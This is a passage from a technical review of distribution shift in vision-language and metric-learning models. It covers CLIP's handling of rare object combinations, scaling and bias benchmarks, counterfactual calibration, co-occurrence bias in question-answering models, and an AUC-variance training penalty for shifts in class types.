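For objects that occur in 1,000,000, 10,000 and 100 training images, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 337,000. One rare object therefore lowers the prediction a great deal. The relationship held for training sets from 3 million to 400 million images and for several network designs. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns an independent understanding of each object.

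These measurements are compatible with Qu and Xie's because the two studies tested different things, though the finding seems to contradict their statement that such models struggle to disentangle concepts.

A new combination in Wiedemer and colleagues' test can consist entirely of familiar pairs. A photograph of a dog, a bench, a bicycle and a kite counts as new if the four never appeared together, even if dogs on benches and bicycles beside benches are common. This helps explain why 89–98% of the examples in the caption-finding task counted as new. Wiedemer and colleagues leave partial combinations for future work. Some combinations counted as new may also have occurred in training images whose captions didn't name every object.

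An unusual combination can make retrieval easier. If only one photograph in the collection shows a dog with an accordion, recognising either object narrows the search considerably. In the main results, a search also counts as a success if the right answer is anywhere in the top ten, whereas Qu and Xie required the right class as the first guess among a thousand, with the second object as a distraction.

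Third, the combinations in real photographs are at least plausible, which can't be said of a muffin on a rifle.

CLIP can thus recombine objects, though less accurately when they rarely occur together. Even at the lowest PMI values, it was right on about a third of the generated images, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing. But being able to predict CLIP's performance from how often each object occurs doesn't establish that it understands each object independently. That would require comparing pairs with equally common objects but different PMI values in the same retrieval test.

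*Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison, using video filmed from the wearer's point of view. It counts how often each verb, noun and verb–noun pair occurred in training, and swaps words in the captions to test whether a model matches the right verb to the right noun. More exposure improved retrieval but not the matching of verbs to nouns.

### Larger models, larger datasets

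Qu and Xie compared four sizes of CLIP, all trained on LAION-400M. The gap on generated images shrank only from 14.8 points for the smallest model to 13.4 for the largest.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares 194 public models of this general type on ImageNet and two tests with misleading cues. In CelebA, a model has to tell blond from non-blond people, and blond men are rare. UrbanCars shows a city or country type of car pasted onto a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. For both tests, the score is accuracy on the group where the model does worst, for example country cars in the city beside a traffic light.

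The first two rows are rank correlations, which measure whether larger models or datasets tend to score higher. The third compares models that differ only in size:

| | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with training-set size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

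The 4.2-point drop on UrbanCars is an average of 26 overlapping comparisons within 11 sets of matched models. Twelve comparisons improved and 13 got worse, so the drop is less clear than it looks. Model size alone evidently doesn't determine the result. When only the smallest and largest models in each set are compared, all five sets from the SigLIP families got worse, by 5 to 32 points. Of the other six sets, four improved by 6 to 8 points, one stayed the same and one fell by 46.

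Worst-group accuracy also depends on the wording of the class sentences. A model biased towards "country" for every picture will do badly on some group of city cars even if the background doesn't affect its predictions. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with 80 standard sentence templates, the correlation with model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and object both matched the car, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. For training-set size, the correlations with accuracy were 0.53 and 0.54. Larger models seem to improve mainly where the context helps, while more data seems to help just as much where it conflicts. Larger datasets may supply more counterexamples, which could explain the difference, but models trained on more data also tend to be newer and to differ in other ways.

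Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful selection of the training data. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated set of 2 billion images, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion. They attribute the whole difference to curation, but DFNDR-2B also includes additional training signals, and the two averages cover different network designs. In the same results, models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered collection, and on its unfiltered counterpart, CommonPool-1B, both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although the filtered one led by 23 points on ImageNet. Filtering can evidently improve ordinary accuracy a great deal without reducing reliance on context.

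### Subtracting the background

Counterfactual calibration, the method of Peng and colleagues, corrects CLIP's scores without any retraining. It starts from the contribution that each patch of the image makes to CLIP's representation. Patches that resemble one of the class names count mostly towards an estimate of the object, and the rest count mostly towards an estimate of the background, $C(z)$. The method then subtracts part of the background's own score for each class:

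$$\text{score}(x,y)-\hat\lambda\,\text{score}(C(z),y)$$

Suppose a photo of a land bird over water scores 0.25 for "landbird" and 0.27 for "waterbird", and the water alone scores 0.10 and 0.16. With $\hat\lambda$ = 0.5, subtracting half of the water's scores leaves 0.20 and 0.19, so "landbird" wins. In the derivation above, the ideal score of a background alone is PMI$(y,z)$, so the subtraction removes part of the bonus or penalty a class gets for how often it occurs with that background, relative to chance.

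A second step mixes the object estimate with other backgrounds and averages the resulting scores. The backgrounds can come from a separate set of scene photographs, from other test images or from written descriptions of scenes. The following results are for one mid-sized CLIP model, with the range covering these three variants. Waterbirds is a collection of birds pasted onto land or water, and COCO-GB tests whether accuracy differs between pictures of women and men:

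| Test | CLIP | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 77.2% | 85.4–89.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 50.9% | 67.1–82.7% |
| UrbanCars, usual context | 82.0% | 86.4–89.6% |
| UrbanCars, background changed | 37.2% | 45.6–48.0% |
| UrbanCars, other object changed | 70.0% | 71.2–78.0% |
| COCO-GB, gap between women and men | 6.2 points | 0.8–2.6 points |

Unlike most remedies for correlation shift, this one also improved accuracy where the usual correlation held. Peng and colleagues say this is because it keeps the part of the representation in which object and background reinforce each other. But when the background changed, accuracy on UrbanCars was still below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the three variants, the one with written descriptions had the highest average accuracy on Waterbirds but the lowest worst-group accuracy.

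The method depends on separating object and background patch by patch. It can remove the water around a bird but not the yellow of an aubergine, because the colour and the vegetable occupy the same patches. Even for backgrounds the separation is incomplete, because the network mixes information between patches before the method weighs them.

### Models that answer questions

Many multimodal models answer questions about pictures by combining an image encoder with a language model. Qu and Xie tested LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP as its image encoder. They averaged the PMI over all the word pairs in each question and its correct answer. Accuracy differed by 15 points between the questions with the highest 5% and lowest 5% of average PMI, both on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, and on the open questions of VQAv2, a general test. With OpenAI's CLIP as the encoder, the gaps were 10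 and 13 points even though the PMI values came from LAION-400M, so web collections evidently share many of the same co-occurrences.

A larger image encoder again made little difference. Between the smallest and largest versions, the gap narrowed from 15.8 to 14.0 points on open VQAv2 questions and from 16.1 to 15.3 on TextVQA.

Qu and Xie trace these gaps to CLIP, but the language model could also produce them. "Banana" and "yellow" have a high PMI, so a language model can guess a banana's colour without the image. Running the same questions without the images would show how much of each gap comes from guessing.

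Qu and Xie also report that the model answers "yes" more often when the words in a question usually go together. They measured this only on questions where "yes" was correct, so the result could reflect higher accuracy rather than a bias toward "yes". Testing questions where "no" is correct would distinguish the two.

These are older models. For the leading models of 2026, the companies don't publish the training data, so nobody outside can compute the PMI of a pair and compare it with accuracy. Researchers can still test such models on pictures that contradict common knowledge. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CDH-Bench*, generated 300 such pictures, each with an ordinary counterpart, and asked the same multiple-choice question about both. A hundred of the pairs concern attributes, such as a blue banana or transparent wood. These are results for four of the eight models on those pairs:

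| Model | Ordinary picture | Unusual picture | Errors that chose the usual attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 84% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 94% | 76% | 96% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 69% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 58% | 88% |

Each question had three wrong answers, so if the errors had been random, about a third would have been the usual attribute. The models were evidently biased toward what is normally true. The differences were smaller in a yes-or-no version, where GPT-5.4 scored 86% on the ordinary pictures and 68% on the unusual ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83% and 85%.

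The test can't show whether the preference comes from images or from text, since a language model can also learn from text that bananas are yellow. Some attributes are also hard to see. One question is whether foam is light and airy or dense and heavy, which a picture may not show. People checked every image, but clean examples are hard to generate. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 89% of the generated pictures with altered colours passed inspection, but only 36% of those with altered object counts did.

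Chen, Hu and colleagues also compared sizes of one model, Qwen3-VL, across all their questions. The standard version's accuracy on unusual pictures rose from 36% at 2 billion parameters to 51% at 32 billion. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures rose almost as much, from 81% to 93%, so the gap only narrowed from 45 to 42 points. The versions that reason step by step before answering did better than the standard ones on unusual pictures at every size, and their gap narrowed from 39 to 36 points.

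In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) asked models what several scenes had in common. The models more often reported things that weren't there when the scenes contained similar objects, and the researchers suspect this is because such objects appear together in training data. Larger models did modestly better, and training on several images at a time helped more.

The models in CDH-Bench were current in March 2026, but stronger ones have since replaced them. For the newest models, there seem to be no published results that separate errors caused by reliance on co-occurrence from other errors.

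## A change in an attribute that nobody recorded

Class–attribute tables and caption counts are no help if nobody recorded the attribute that changes.

*Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning* (Slavutsky and Benjamini, 2023) studies this problem for systems that judge whether two images belong to the same class. In one example, a building's face recognition system treats each person as a class and compares the camera's picture with a stored photograph, so a new person needs only one reference photograph, with no training images or written description. But if the neighbourhood's population changes, the system has to tell apart people of a kind that was rare in training, and its developer may not know which characteristic matters.

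*VeriCam* (2026) uses the same judgement to sort images of unknown classes. It estimates the probability that two images share a class, links the images in a graph, and looks for clusters.

Slavutsky and Benjamini assume that each class has a type $a$, such as "blond" or "dark-haired" for people. The probability of drawing class $c$ is $P(c)$ in training and $Q(c)$ in deployment:

$$P(c)=\sum_a P(c\mid a)\,P(a),\qquad Q(c)=\sum_a P(c\mid a)\,Q(a)$$

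As in target shift, only the shares $P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ differ, while the images of any given class do not change. A type can also be a combination such as "furry but not brown", so the model also covers changes in attribute correlations.

### Two families of butterflies

Suppose a system compares butterflies by a single measurement. Species differ mainly in colour in family A and mainly in eyespots in family B, while wing shape varies moderately in both. The butterflies are invented, but the variances come from a simulation by Slavutsky and Benjamini. Images of one species have a variance of 1 on each measurement. The species averages have a variance of 2 on the family's best measurement, 0.1 on its worst and 1 on wing shape.

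The usual score for such a system is the AUC, the probability that two images of the same class are closer together than two images of different classes. Guessing gives 50%. If the species averages have variance $\nu$ and everything follows a bell curve, the AUC for one measurement is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{1+\nu}$$

When the two species come from different families, $\nu$ is the average of the two variances. In training, 90% of species belong to family A, so 81% of different-species pairs are both from A, 18% are mixed and 1% are both from B. In deployment, the shares of the families reverse. This gives the following scores (derived here):

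| Measurement | Two A species | One of each | Two B species | 90% A (training) | 10% A (deployment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 66.7% | 61.2% | 51.5% | 65.5% | 53.4% |
| Eyespots | 51.5% | 61.2% | 66.7% | 53.4% | 65.5% |
| Wing shape | 60.8% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 60.8% |

If the system could use only one measurement, training would favour colour, which is 4.7 points better than wing shape on the training mix. After the change, colour is 7.4 points worse than wing shape. The butterflies look the same as before, but most comparisons now involve two species that colour hardly separates.

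A real system can combine many measurements, so it doesn't have to ignore eyespots completely. But training gives them little weight, because they mostly add noise when the system compares two A species. The simulation has five features like wing shape, ten like colour and ten like eyespots. With these numbers, minimising a simplified training loss gives each eyespot feature about a fifth of the weight of each colour feature in the squared distance (also derived here).

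### Making the mix vary

A developer who knew that family mattered could easily give the B species more weight. Slavutsky and Benjamini's method works without that knowledge, because small random samples of classes differ in their mix of types. For example, if two of six classes are of the rarer type, four of the 20 possible sets of three classes include both. The rarer type is therefore the majority in a fifth of the sets, although it makes up only a third of the classes.

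They call each such set a synthetic environment. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw many small sets of classes at random.
2. For each class in a set, draw some pairs of images from that class and equally many pairs that combine it with another class in the set.
3. Compute the loss and the AUC separately for each set.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the average loss plus a penalty for uneven AUC.

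The loss for a pair at distance $d$ is $d^2$ if the images share a class and $\max(0,\,m-d)^2$ if they don't, so it pulls images of the same class together and pushes others at least a margin $m$ apart. With $n$ sets, the full objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\ell_l(\theta)+\lambda\,\text{Var}\big(\text{AUC}_1(\theta),\dots,\text{AUC}_n(\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\ell_l$ for the average loss in set $l$. The exact AUC jumps whenever two distances change order, which gives the network no gradient to follow. Slavutsky and Benjamini therefore replace each yes-or-no comparison with a smooth curve between 0 and 1.

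Most of the effect comes from the penalty. If 10% of classes are of the rarer type, about 1% of random two-class sets contain only that type, the same share as among pairs of different classes in ordinary training. Drawing classes in sets therefore leaves the average loss about the same, but it lets the penalty respond to the sets where the system does badly.

Suppose three sets have AUCs of 95%, 95% and 65%. Raising the weakest to 75% lowers the variance from 0.020 to 0.009. Lowering the two strong sets to 85% would reduce it by exactly as much, so only the loss term keeps the network from reducing the variance by getting worse on the strong sets. The penalty also applies whether the difficulty comes from a rare type or from two species that look alike, and it will push the network to improve on both.

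Slavutsky and Benjamini compared their penalty with three that researchers had already used on training data from several real sources, such as different hospitals. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every environment. CLOvE penalises a mismatch between confidence and accuracy in each environment, and VarREx penalises the variance of the loss across environments. Slavutsky and Benjamini expected the loss to be a poor guide here, because distances can change a lot without changing which pairs are closer.

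### How many sets?

To learn to separate two classes of the rarer type, the network has to see both in the same set. With sets of two and a large pool of classes, this happens in a share $\rho^2$ of sets, where $\rho$ is the share of the rarer type. The number of sets that includes at least one such pair with probability $1-\alpha$ is then

$$n\approx\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-\rho^2)}$$

The developer has to choose the smallest $\rho$ worth protecting without knowing the attribute. For the simulation, Slavutsky and Benjamini chose 10% and set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gave them 68 sets per step. Each step therefore had only about an even chance of including a pair from the rarer type. A 95% chance would require about 298 sets. Since every step draws new sets, such pairs still appear regularly during training.

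### The simulation

The simulated data followed the butterfly example, with extra features that separate no classes at all. A linear network reduced all the features to 16 numbers. Slavutsky and Benjamini trained it on one mix of types and tested it on new classes, drawn either from the same mix or from the reverse. These are average AUCs over ten repetitions:

| Rarer type in training | Ordinary, same mix | Ordinary, reversed | AUC penalty, same mix | AUC penalty, reversed |
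|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.8% | 73.1% | 95.0% | 76.7% |
| 10% | 94.8% | 80.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| 30% | 91.3% | 88.3% | 91.2% | 88.1% |

The ordinary network lost 21.7 points when the mix reversed from 5% to 95%, and the penalty recovered 3.6 of them. At 10%, it recovered 3.0 of 14.0. It cost almost nothing when the mix stayed the same, which makes it attractive as a precaution, but most of the loss remained. With 30% of the rarer type in training, there was little to repair and the penalty didn't help. (The appendix gives 90.2% in its text for the ordinary network in that case, not 88.3%, so I wouldn't read much into small differences there.)

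Sampling in sets without a penalty scored 72.7% and 81.0% on the reversed mixes at 5% and 10%, about the same as ordinary training. This suggests that the penalty matters more than the sampling.

Slavutsky and Benjamini also examined which features the networks used. Ordinary training favoured features that suit the common type, while training with the AUC penalty gave those features the least importance and favoured the shared features and those that suit the rarer type. Surprisingly, this didn't hurt performance on the original mix. The reason may be that the measure of importance adds up a feature's weights with their signs, so positive and negative weights cancel. A feature with weights of +1 and −1 gets an importance of zero, even though it affects the distance as much as a feature with two weights of +1.

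### Butterflies and faces

The butterfly experiment used ETHEC, a collection of 47,978 images of 561 species. Slavutsky and Benjamini took two families, the Lycaenidae and the Nymphalidae. The Nymphalidae supplied 10% of the species in training and 90% in the shifted test. For faces they used CelebA, which has 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities. About 95% of the people in training were not blond, and 95% of those in the shifted test were. In both experiments the network had to compare classes it had never seen. These are the average AUCs:

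| Penalty | Butterflies, same mix | Butterflies, reversed | Faces, same mix | Faces, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.9% | 78.6% | 82.6% | 66.6% |
| IRM | 87.9% | 79.5% | 84.3% | 65.9% |
| CLOvE | 88.8% | 80.0% | 85.3% | 67.7% |
| VarREx | 87.7% | 80.5% | 83.4% | 67.6% |
| Variance of AUC | 87.2% | 83.8% | 83.6% | 69.7% |

The AUC penalty did best on both reversed mixes, gaining 5.2 points on butterflies and 3.1 on faces. Both gains were significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.04 for butterflies and 0.006 for faces), though the butterfly results varied considerably between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. IRM did worse than ordinary training on the faces, which fits the description of IRM in the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) as hard to optimise and often disappointing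 in practice.

Slavutsky and Benjamini didn't use the attribute that changed to choose their settings, although both datasets record it. As a substitute, they ranked the examples along the direction in which the data varied most and treated the top 10% as the rarer type. This made the tuning unusually fair, because a developer who doesn't know what will change could do the same.

They also compared the two networks' losses on different kinds of pairs. The improvement came mainly from pairs of different classes that both belonged to the rarer type, as the butterfly example would suggest.

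It is harder to tell how much of the original drop a better method could recover. The two types in the simulation are symmetric, so the whole drop comes from training on the wrong mix, but real types can differ in difficulty. Blond men are rare in CelebA, so a test on mostly blond people is also mostly on women. The system then gets fewer easy comparisons between a man and a woman, and some of the 16-point drop might remain even if it had trained on blond people. Training and testing on the same mostly blond mix would have measured this, but the study doesn't include that test.

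The example also shows that an unrecorded attribute can change along with a recorded one. Someone who knew only about hair colour would miss the change in the share of women. Slavutsky and Benjamini leave shifts in several correlated attributes to future work.

### What sampling can't supply

Random sets can only rearrange the classes in the training data. If none of those classes is furry and white, no set will include one that is, and the penalty can't show that the network would fail on such animals. Unlike grouped adversarial learning, this method doesn't use the descriptions of the unseen classes, which can show that such animals will appear.

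Rare combinations are also a problem. If a combination is found in 1% of classes, both classes in a pair will have it only once in 10,000 pairs. With 150 pairs per step, as in the face experiment, that would happen about once every 67 steps. Having thousands of classes also helps. If 10% of AwA2's 40 seen animals had the rarer combination, those four animals would form only six different pairs to learn from, however often the sampling repeated them.

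Larger sets don't solve this, because their mix of class types stays closer to the overall mix. If 10% of classes are of the rarer type, a random set of ten includes at least nine of that type about once in 110 million draws. The method depends on very small sets, and the experiments all used sets of two.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, give a general version of this limit. They divide the possible inputs into bins and prove that, with enough random samples, at least one will come close to the unknown test distribution, provided that every bin in the test data also occurs in the training data. If the training data lacks some of those bins, the proof covers only the rest. The number of samples needed grows roughly exponentially for a closer match.

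Their method reuses synthetic environments to estimate how uncertain a prediction should be. It draws small samples of images, not classes, and trains a model to do about equally well on all of them. In three CelebA experiments, an attribute such as pale skin or grey hair was present in 90% of the 500 training images and 10% of the test images. The method was more accurate than three earlier methods in all of these experiments and in three others with blurred or low-contrast images.

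The proof probably doesn't explain those CelebA results. Training took 50 steps, each using ten samples of 20 images. With 10% of images lacking the attribute, the chance that at least half of the images lacked it in any of those 500 samples is about 0.4%. In the test set, 90% of images lacked it. Either much milder variation is enough to help, or the gain comes from other parts of the method. Testing the method without the synthetic environments would have helped show which, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

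These experiments also use the same labels in training and testing, so they don't test the method on new classes. Independent tests of the original version seem scarce.

Clustering might produce more extreme mixes than random sampling. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) simulates shifts without attribute labels by sorting images into six clusters and building different training and test groups from them. A set of classes drawn from one cluster could be both large and unusual. But this works only if the clusters follow the attribute that will change. In a collection of faces, they might follow lighting or pose instead, and the share of blond people could be about the same in every cluster.
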